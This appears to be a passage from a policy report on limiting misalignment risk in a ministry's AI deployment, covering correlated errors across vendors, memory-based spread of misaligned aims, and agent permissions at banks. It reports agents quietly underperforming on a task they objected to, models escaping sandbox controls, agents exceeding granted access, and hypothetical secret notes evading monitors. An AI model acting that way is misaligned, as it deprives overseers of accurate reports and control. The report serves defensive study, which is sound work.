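About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a buyer would have gained little by hiring one team from each.

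Knight and Leveson stressed that they had studied a single small program. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, raised a more basic difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The 1-in-10,000 figure for four AI providers is even harder to confirm, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to observe.

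Because AI-written code is cheap, researchers are again testing whether separately written programs fail independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Voting among the programs gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and no group of models beat the best single model. Mixing models helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

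*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an experiment by Ron and colleagues. Voting among three AI-written versions cut mean failures from about 387 to 131. The two findings are compatible, since a vote can beat the average version without beating the best.

### Whether language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs from 71 models on one public leaderboard did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

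Buying from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the smaller leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the larger. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them, so a buyer who split work between those two would have gained very little protection against shared errors.

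Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a more refined measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If each is right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, they should agree on about 65 per cent of them. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 75 per cent, their CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

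Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. This is a problem for a buyer who wants several excellent models, though the models in both 2025 studies are now well behind the best current ones.

Two papers from 2026 also found that models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which used medical questions, many of the high-risk errors made by groups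 of three models were unanimous.

But the overlap is far from complete. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between the sets of problems they solved correctly. A second model that independent would catch some of the first one's errors.

Models may also share errors because some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by measuring, for each question, how often the other models agree when they are wrong. It treats only agreement above that level as evidence that a pair's errors are linked. The cause of a shared error hardly matters when one model checks another, since the checker misses the error either way, but it matters much more to anyone trying to infer a common flaw in training.

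None of these studies measured hidden aims, and two models could share blind spots about Colombian law but still have different aims. The results suggest that separate companies can end up with the same defects, which makes a shared cause of misalignment plausible. They don't show whether such a cause accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points in the example or only 1.

### More ways in, biased checkers and few suppliers

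Every extra supplier adds staff, software and credentials that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit. How much this matters depends on whether a provider can act alone. If any of four models can change a payment system on its own, the government could lose control of the system through any one of them. If two models must agree on each change, a single compromised model can only block changes. Each model should therefore have only the access its job requires, and actions that are hard to reverse should need joint approval.

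Joint approval works best when there is something safe to do after a disagreement. Knight and Leveson described two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. The ministry can likewise send disputed cases to an official, but this works only while officials can still decide such cases themselves.

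Checkers may also favour models that resemble them, so using a reviewer from another company does not guarantee neutrality. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a more accurate Llama model from Meta. The study does not establish that similarity caused the higher marks, because the researchers could not make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

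Models can also become alike after the purchase. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation between models directly, and doing so again after every update. The ministry could do this with a few hundred of its past cases whose correct answers it knows.

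The most practical objection is that few companies make models good enough for critical work. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a demanding science benchmark. It expected the field to narrow as costs rose, AI sped up its own development and governments centralised projects. The Pentagon did have contracts with three other developers in 2026, so the field had not narrowed to one. But a buyer who insists on several providers will often have to accept a second-best model for some of the work.

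That loss counts most heavily against voting, since the best single model often beats the group. Dividing the work and keeping a standby serve other purposes, which may justify some loss of accuracy. For a vote, the most accurate models may be the wrong choice. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that they would be the best choice if errors were independent. In its example, however, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72 per cent answered a question correctly, while a group averaging 81 per cent got it wrong because nearly all its GPT models shared the error.

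Existing rules address dependence on a supplier without requiring a second one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to consider how hard a critical technology supplier would be to replace and to keep an exit plan. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget directed federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI, but it exempted national security systems, which are the main concern of the Forethought proposal. Neither document requires a buyer to check whether two suppliers' models fail on the same cases.

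## Limiting persistent memory: Redwood Research's proposals

Persistent memory could make the transport ministry's model misaligned even if it was sound when the ministry bought it. Buying from several developers does little to prevent this, because stored notes pass between copies of the same model. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how a rare disposition could spread this way and proposes measures against it. The post calls deployment-time spread "memetic spread".

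### Four kinds of memory

The simplest kind of persistent memory is a bank of text notes. After a task, the model writes down what might help later, and software shows the relevant notes to later copies. One copy at the ministry might write that permit appeals go faster when the model drafts the reply before an official reads the file. If later copies follow this advice and write similar notes, a habit that began with one copy in a thousand could become standard.

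A vector store converts each entry into a list of numbers and retrieves the entries closest to the current task. In many systems, people can still read the text behind the numbers. Redwood also considered stores of neural activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. A disposition could spread through these stores in the same way, but people could not read the entry that carried it.

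Shared codebases and office chat channels also act as memory, because a comment that one copy of a model leaves in a program reaches every copy that later edits it. Copies might influence each other this way without intending to, since models tend to continue patterns they find in their input.

Finally, a developer could retrain the model every few days on recent code, conversations and events so that it can recall them without looking them up. A disposition that got into this material could spread to every copy at once. Redwood doubted that retraining would work as memory if it only rewarded good answers, because people decide what to reward and a model has no obvious way to send a message through such training.

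All four channels can also carry harmless habits. Redwood worried about long-term aims in particular because a copy with such an aim, unlike one that cares only about its current task, has a reason to pass it on. More copies would then work towards it.

### Why tests before release may miss it

In Redwood's main example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. Usually its response is trivial, such as replacing the filler text its copies process with something more pleasant. Occasionally it secretly leaves a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read, urging later copies to improve AI welfare, because it expects the company to object to the cost. Over many tasks, the concern could grow into a lasting aim, strong enough for the model to seek power over the company by corrupting the training data of future models. Redwood concedes that the motive might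 be justifiable, which could make the note more persuasive to later copies.

Testers would rarely see any of this before release. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 100,000 produces such a note. A test of 10,000 tasks would produce no such notes about 90 per cent of the time, while ten million tasks in real use would produce about 100. Testers could give the model a large artificial memory bank, but it would lack the long history of a real one, in which copies of the model reused some notes and ignored others. Redwood argued that no auditing budget would be large enough to recreate that history.

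Anthropic has found that its tests can miss serious misbehaviour even when memory plays no known part. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. After cybersecurity incidents involving a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

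### Agents that learn bad habits

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from experience. They had a coding agent built on a large Qwen model work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that helped. Before this, the agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. When given its own strategies, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

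In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions, the feedback each action had received, and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. Without the histories, no model did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the 60 per cent figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The experiment does show how much a bad memory can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same.

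The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had refunded an unreasonable claim, received a high rating, and started to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. By contrast, when the researchers retrained two small models on tasks the models had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. An auditor who extrapolates from a flat trend would therefore miss the sudden decline that a single remembered success can cause.

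Code that an agent writes and keeps can store mistakes in the same way. Shao and colleagues found that, on average across eight models, agents acted unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time when they had written a tool for one task and then faced a riskier task. Some of the tools were flawed, and in other cases the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

Telling the agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent, and the average rate of unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) studies the same problem using memory banks that mix correct and misleading entries. For example, an agent might store the advice that caffeine relieves headaches because one user felt better straight away.

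None of these agents was trying to pass on an aim. The experiments support the first half of Redwood's argument, that memory can undo good behaviour after release, but they don't test whether long-term aims spread better than other habits.

Another kind of test checks whether a model will continue misbehaviour already under way. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) placed 500 transcripts of misaligned actions in models' contexts, as though each model had already taken those actions, and recorded whether it continued or confessed. A scheming model would find it hard to cheat this test consistently, because it would have to confess to the misdeeds in every fake transcript but never to its own. However, a model that realises it did not write the transcript might behave differently from one in the middle of a real task, so the researchers also asked the models whether they had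 noticed.

### From a hypothetical to company risk reports

In 2025 Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. A year later, its post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argued that such spread was the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently misaligned and work against its developer. A model that becomes misaligned during deployment may need less ability to become dangerous than one that schemes from the start, because it doesn't have to hide its aims through most of its training and testing. Even so, the post called the outcome "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning.

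The 2026 post cites as a precedent an episode in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in public replies on X. Redwood interpreted this as a character trait that arose by chance and spread during deployment, with the public posts serving as shared memory. xAI blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok too likely to echo the posts it was replying to. The two accounts are compatible, but xAI's makes the case a weaker precedent because the developer's own change allowed the behaviour to spread through posts. Grok's behaviour was also so blatant that users noticed it at once, whereas they would not immediately notice a slight bias in permit decisions.

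Redwood then compared what companies had published about their models and found a discussion of this kind of spread only in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report for Claude Mythos Preview. It found none in the documents for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic had already used the same section heading in its February 2026 risk report.

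Section 5.5.3 of the Mythos report considers a copy of the model that becomes misaligned because of something it encounters in its work, and then tries to spread its new aims to other copies. It could do this by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on its behalf. Anthropic argued that automated monitors or employees look at the text in all these channels, and that models still struggle to write encoded messages that a monitor can't decipher. If a large amount of this text reached hundreds of copies within a few days, somebody would probably notice. Copies could also communicate over the open internet, which is monitored less, but Anthropic considered this risk low because few outsiders had access to Mythos.

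Redwood largely agreed with this analysis but objected that the report's overall risk assessment ignored it. Redwood asked Anthropic to treat the spread of misaligned aims between copies as a separate risk pathway, and to assess whether the model's motives would stay stable throughout deployment. It also doubted that a clean record so far would prove much about more capable models, because a misaligned copy might not try to spread its aims until it saw a good opportunity.

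Gradual accumulation also weakens Anthropic's argument, which is strongest for complex plans that are passed on quickly, since these involve a lot of unusual text in a short time. Monitors would have far less to notice in one sentence of plausible advice about permit appeals, passed on over two years.

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), lists the eight risk pathways that Anthropic considers, and spread between copies is not among them. Anthropic's report does cover misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which the company is less confident about ruling out. Anthropic's monitors cover some internal traffic in full and sample the rest, and researchers manually review about 50 flagged transcripts a week.

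The same report contains the closest known parallel to Redwood's scenario. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes how Anthropic set several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and sent their results to an automated scorer. One agent accepted that this was legitimate research but felt it amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It decided to polish existing techniques instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents read it and did the same. The scores still looked normal, and three days passed before someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook.

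The agent acted on a moral objection rather than to gain power, and it recorded the objection openly. But one copy's choice spread through shared memory while the usual measurements looked healthy. As Anthropic predicted, a person noticed within days, but only because the refusal slowed the work. A note that made the agents faster might have stayed in memory much longer.

### Redwood's measures, one by one

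Unlike a model that schemed from the start, a model affected by deployment-time spread was acceptable at release. The developer can therefore go back to that state and use a fresh copy to help look for the problem.

If the ministry gave each of its ten offices a separate memory bank, a bad note in one could not spread to the other nine through memory alone. Officials could also compare the offices and ask why one had started deciding appeals differently. The drawback is that every office has to learn the same lessons for itself. Separation also fails if copies of the model can communicate through a shared codebase, or if the model tends to write the same note everywhere.

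The ministry could have a copy of the model with no stored notes decide a sample of the same cases. Any consistent difference from the usual copy's decisions would suggest that the notes caused it, because the two copies are otherwise identical. The comparison can't detect a bias that both copies learned in training. Redwood also suggested using a copy without memory as a monitor. Such a monitor can't pick up a bad disposition from the notes, but it may fail to recognise a bad action without knowing the background, and running it costs extra.

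**Periodic deletion or reset.** Deleting the notes removes bad advice that nobody has found, and restoring earlier weights does the same for retraining. The Shao experiments offer some support, since the models did nothing unsafe in the 40 cases where they had no histories. But deletion and resets also remove useful knowledge. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, imagine an assistant that has forgotten its user's peanut allergy and orders a spring roll with peanut sauce. They also point out that asking users to approve each memory creates so much friction that many would give up or agree to everything.

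Storing a model's memory as plain-language notes, rather than neural activations, lets people and monitors check it. Redwood expected that this might make a model less competitive if unreadable memory works better. A model might also hide a message in ordinary-looking text, or influence later copies through examples that each look harmless. The notes are also useless as a safeguard if nobody reads them, as the three days with the notebook showed, so an institution that uses this measure has to pay someone to read them.

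Software can count how often copies of a model retrieve each note and flag notes that spread unusually fast or are followed by changes in behaviour. This takes little computation and works even on entries that people can't read. But the most useful notes also spread fastest, so a tip on how to open an old file format could easily spread faster than a harmful note. Copies that reword the harmful note each time would also split its count among several entries.

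**Repeated audits.** Rerunning the pre-release tests during deployment could catch new changes in the model. The tests have to include the memory the model has built up, or they only re-examine the original model. Redwood noted that audits take a lot of work and that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. The sudden collapse at round 60 also suggests that a yearly audit could leave a bad habit in place for most of a year.

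Redwood expected the most protection for the least lost capability from repeated audits, a monitor without memory, and asking the model itself to search its memory for signs of spread, though a copy that agrees with a bad note may decide not to report it. Redwood ranked limits on memory itself lower, presumably because they reduce usefulness more. That ranking makes sense for an AI company with a team of auditors, but a ministry without one may find deletion more attractive, because it works even if nobody recognises what is wrong.

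### What a reset leaves behind

A hypothetical example shows why the timing of resets matters. If the number of copies of a note grew 1.5-fold each week, each original would become about 5 copies after four weeks (1.5⁴) and about 38,000 after 26 weeks without a reset. In practice, growth would slow once most tasks already involved the note.

A reset every four weeks stops this if it deletes everything, but copies of the note may survive in places the reset doesn't reach.

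| Share surviving each four-week reset | Copies after 26 weeks, starting from one |
|---|---|
| No resets | about 38,000 |
| 50% | about 590 |
| 25% | about 9 |
| 10% | 0.04, so probably none |

The total shrinks from one reset to the next only if each reset removes more than about 80 per cent of it. A weekly reset would need to remove only a third, while one every eight weeks would need to remove 96 per cent. Deletion leaves the model's original tendency in place, so a new copy may write the same note again. That note then has only until the next reset to spread.

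At the ministry, advice from a deleted note could survive in policy papers, code comments, email and backups. If the developer had retrained the model on those documents, the advice would also be in the weights. A copy of the model with the right credentials might have changed the standing instructions that every other copy receives.

Users can also carry text from one session to the next. One reader of Redwood's 2025 post asked whether they might serve as a memory bank between prompts. Staff already do this when they save a prompt that works well and paste it into the next session, usually for good reasons. They may do it more after a reset, to get their assistant working as it did before. GPT-4o users who had built working habits around that model would have had good reason to try. Nobody appears to have measured how much text returns this way.

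Rules that make it easier to switch suppliers could make this worse. Frazier and Joseph warn that users are locked in if they can't take an agent's memories to a competitor. But transferring memories to a new developer's model also transfers any faults in them.

A reasonable compromise would be to carry over only facts that an official has checked, such as form numbers, deadlines and file locations. Each reset would delete any advice on how to decide cases. New copies would still be able to find the appeals procedure, but they would no longer inherit a note to draft the reply before anyone had read the file.

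## Limiting standing permissions: how US banks restrict their AI agents

Clearing a model's notes does not remove its standing permissions, the access that outlasts its task. The transport ministry's model might receive a key to the permit database in March to sort one batch of appeals and still be able to open the database in December, although nobody decided that it should keep the access.

Once an access key expires, a model can't use it, whatever the model's motive. In November 2026 Reuters reported that several US banks were tightening such limits on their own AI agents. The banks feared a sudden break-in, so their example is more useful for learning how to restrict an agent than for judging whether the restrictions slow a gradual gain in influence.

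### One request, from grant to revocation

Security engineers start from the principle of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its current task requires. Under this principle, an AI agent needs its own identity and a credential that covers only one task and expires unless someone renews it.

Suppose the ministry asks its model to move 40 appeal files from the permits office to the archive. The software that starts the agent gives that copy its own identity, with a record of who started it and for what task. The agent then requests read access to one folder and write access to another for half an hour. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, checks the request against a list of permissions allowed for this kind of job and grants it. If the agent had also requested permission to delete files, the program would have denied the request or sent it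 to an official.

The agent now receives a token, a piece of data that it presents each time it opens or moves a file. An ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. A safer design ties the token to a secret key that only this copy of the agent has, so a thief can't use the token without the key. Each move goes into a log that the agent cannot alter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes a design that lets the agent extend its time if the job overruns, but never its permissions. The token stops working when the job ends, and an official can cancel it sooner if something looks wrong. The agent must make a new request for the next batch of files.

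An agent's access token should last only as long as its task. If the agent finishes in two minutes but holds a standard 15-minute token, any use of the token in the remaining 13 minutes would be for something nobody requested.

The brokerage Charles Schwab plans to apply a simple form of least privilege to its customers' own AI assistants. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, the planned connection would let an assistant look up balances and do research but not move money.

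### Shared accounts and old keys

Many organisations instead give the agent an employee's password, which is much easier. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that this has quickly become a common pattern. When an agent works through an employee's account, the log attributes the agent's actions to the employee. Nobody can later tell the employee's choices from the agent's, so a slight bias in the agent's choices would be almost impossible to measure. NIST wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs them.

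The post also criticises long-lived keys and tokens. They are often the fastest way to get a trial running, but people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent trying to finish its task may find a forgotten key and gain access that nobody meant it to have. Cancelling the agent's own credentials therefore achieves little if it can still find and use other people's old keys.

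None of this is new to security staff, as NIST itself says, and many of the technical standards needed to do better already exist. But the post is non-binding advice. In its February paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking for comments on whether a demonstration project would be worthwhile.

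### What the banks changed

During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products.

Several large and mid-sized banks then set up teams to find out whether their own agents could get round restrictions in the same way, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). The report cites unnamed people as its sources for each change.

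| Measure | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems and improving detection of harmful activity | 4 |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and find the processes it started | 4 |
| Testing and strengthening the barriers between agents and passwords, activity records and security controls | 3 |
| Narrowing agents' credentials and the systems they may use | 2 |
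| Bringing agents into existing identity and access programmes | 2 |
| Limiting how long an agent can keep working | 1 |
| Limiting how much work an agent can do | 1 |
| Recording what an agent opened and did, and whether a person approved it | 1 |
| Testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | 1 |

A measure that only one source described may be in use at only one bank. Reuters does not name the banks that took these steps, and no bank had suffered an incident of this kind, so there is no known attack that the measures stopped. Some of the controls existed before July. In 2025 BNY, a large New York bank, already gave its agents company logins and human managers, according to Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported in June 2025 that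 one BNY agent found security flaws, wrote fixes and asked a manager to approve them, and that neither of the bank's two types of agent had broad access to company information.

Several of these measures would do little to stop an agent from gaining influence slowly, since a bank would hardly use its kill switch over a slight bias in close decisions. Narrower credentials are more useful because they limit how much access an agent gains with each new job. The records may matter most in the long run, because a bank that stores them where agents cannot edit them, and notes which actions a person approved, can later check whether agents have come to do more on their own.

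One of the banking sources concluded from the July incident that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. A much smaller incident two months later supports that view.

### How an "Always" setting sold a keyboard

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that Muse agreed to a deal with a buyer and gave him Robb's home address. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 p.m. While he waited outside, he received an automatic reply saying "Yep I'm here!", but Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left without the keyboard and gave Robb a bad rating, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*.

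Robb first said he had never approved this. After going through the records with Meta, he added that Muse had let him choose between one-time and permanent permission to message buyers, and that he had picked "Allow Always". SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* explains that Muse's reply template also contained the pickup address he had typed in. Robb had expected the agent to check with him before accepting a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy settings, and according to Robb it promised to explain the permission more clearly.

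Robb had in effect given Muse two separate permissions, one to reply automatically and one to use an address as the pickup point. Muse told him afterwards that it had wrongly taken the two together as permission to send the address to buyers. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the records. When Robb told Muse to stop sharing the address and asked friends to test it, Muse gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a column based on the Guardian's reporting. His instruction presumably did not revoke the underlying permission.

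Nothing suggests that Muse was trying to gain influence over anybody. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* describes how Meta had designed it to ask before sensitive actions and to let users give it permission to read but not send. Robb lost control of the sale because he could grant permanent permission with one tap, and doing so saved him some trouble.

### Other people who stopped being asked

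For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. In 20 questions, participants decided whether it could share their data with a tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no and be asked again next time. Of the participants, 95.1 per cent chose "always" at least once.

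That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because someone who chose "always" one time in seven would still have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing it at least once in 20 questions. On questions that showed only data the task needed, 82.8 per cent of people chose "always" at least once. Counting each decision about necessary data separately, people chose it about a third of the time, ranging from 22 per cent for finance to 56 per cent for entertainment.

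Wu and colleagues also found that when participants wrongly thought a task needed certain data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by sharing. But the researchers had asked them about privacy beforehand, which tends to make people more careful.

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. In Anthropic's usage data, new users did so throughout about 20 per cent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent, Blockchain News reported. Anthropic calls the shift "a steady accumulation of trust" in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier.

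The trust may be reasonable. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and started watching and stepping in instead. Anthropic points out that some of them may have changed a default they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. A programmer who watches the screen can interrupt a bad edit, but nobody at the ministry is watching when the model uses a nine-month-old key at night.

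### What expiry does to the total

If the ministry grants its model four new permissions a month and never withdraws any, the model will have 96 after two years. If every permission instead expires after a month and nobody renews it, the model will have only about 4 at any time.

Habitual renewal can weaken this safeguard. If officials renew 80 per cent of the expiring permissions, each month's total is 0.8 times the previous month's plus 4 new permissions, and it settles at 4 / (1 − 0.8), or 20.

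| Share renewed each month | Live after one year | Live after two years | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 48 | 96 | No limit |
| 95% | 37 | 57 | 80 |
| 80% | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Requiring renewal limits the total number of permissions, even if officials renew them carelessly. If permissions never expire, the total keeps growing however carefully officials grant new ones. But the limit rises steeply as renewal becomes automatic, from 20 permissions when 80 per cent are renewed to 80 when 95 per cent are. An official should therefore have to name the current task before renewing any permission, and the model should not draft the case for its own access.

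The difference is also larger than the count suggests, because permissions combine, as Robb's two grants did. Microsoft warns that agents collect broad permissions as their jobs expand, and that permissions that look harmless separately can be much more powerful together, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi firm explores security concerns as AI agents act* (2026). Four permissions make 6 pairs, 20 make 190, and 96 make 4,560, which is more than any reviewer will check.

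An agent can also use the access it has to gain more. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* describes Meta's tests of a consumer agent codenamed Hatch, which reportedly got into an employee's Gmail and then changed the password of an account on a health-tracking site without permission. This would count as self-reinforcement in the earlier illustration of growth and removal.

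Automatic expiry is especially valuable because withdrawing access by hand can be difficult. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder. A new session started without that access, but reopening the old session restored it.

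When a permission expires, the model doesn't necessarily lose the information it has already read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds. If the model has copied that history into its stored notes, it can keep using it after the permission ends.

### Approval fatigue, lost usefulness and advice

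People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one, and NIST expects users to click "allow" out of habit when agents prompt them too often. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried mostly offered a poor choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. When the chatbot version of Claude was set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes let actions through without telling the user.

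This objection applies strongly to asking a person about every action, but much less to letting permissions expire. In the example that settles at 20 live permissions, officials make about 24 decisions a month, including new requests, or roughly one each working day. Software can issue short-lived credentials for individual tasks under rules that officials have agreed in advance, and send officials only unusual requests or hard-to-reverse actions.

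Wu and colleagues propose going further, with an assistant that predicts what each user would decide. Theirs was right 85.1 per cent of the time, or wrong about once in seven decisions. It would also learn from people who share too much, so it could turn their careless habits into rules.

Tight permissions also make agents less useful. An agent often finds out what it needs only halfway through a task, and each refusal stops the work. The Pentagon official who complained that the Department's AI platform could not open an inbox was describing this problem. Users in that position may give the agent their own password, which is worse than giving the agent a broad permission in its own name because the log then can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. NIST accordingly argues that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers, and the same is probably true of ministry staff.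 The banks are studying how to detect agents that use an employee's credentials, which suggests that they expect some employees to share them.

A source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models. But all the major US banks still use agents, including in payments and wealth management, so the technology is still of some use to them under the restrictions. Cutting off an agent is more disruptive when it does essential work, which is why banks are testing backups. A backup that relies on staff will work only if they can still do the agent's job.

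Permission limits do the least to restrict influence through advice. The model that writes the ministry's policy papers needs only to read some files and send text to an official, so it could recommend automated appeals with the narrowest credential described here. BNY's agent can also influence the bank's software through the repairs it proposes, even though a manager has to approve them.

The ministry can at least ensure that the model recommending a change lacks the credentials to carry it out, so a person has to act before the change happens. How well this works depends on that person. If an official signs whatever the model drafts, the model in effect has the official's permissions, and an expiry date on its own credentials does not limit what it can do through the official.

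## Auditing long-term trends: disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

If officials at the transport ministry gradually stop reading the model's drafts, the share sent out unchanged will rise from year to year, even though no single signature will reveal the change. A trend audit tracks figures like this against a fixed baseline, so the ministry can see when to reduce the model's influence, before the model becomes hard to remove.

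*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that long-running studies or methods like time-series forecasting might reveal a slow loss of human control over military systems before the worst effects occur, but adds that researchers still need a formal definition of what they are looking for. The closest thing to a working example of such an audit comes from consumers' conversations with Claude, which are often about their private lives.

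### Rating 1.5 million conversations

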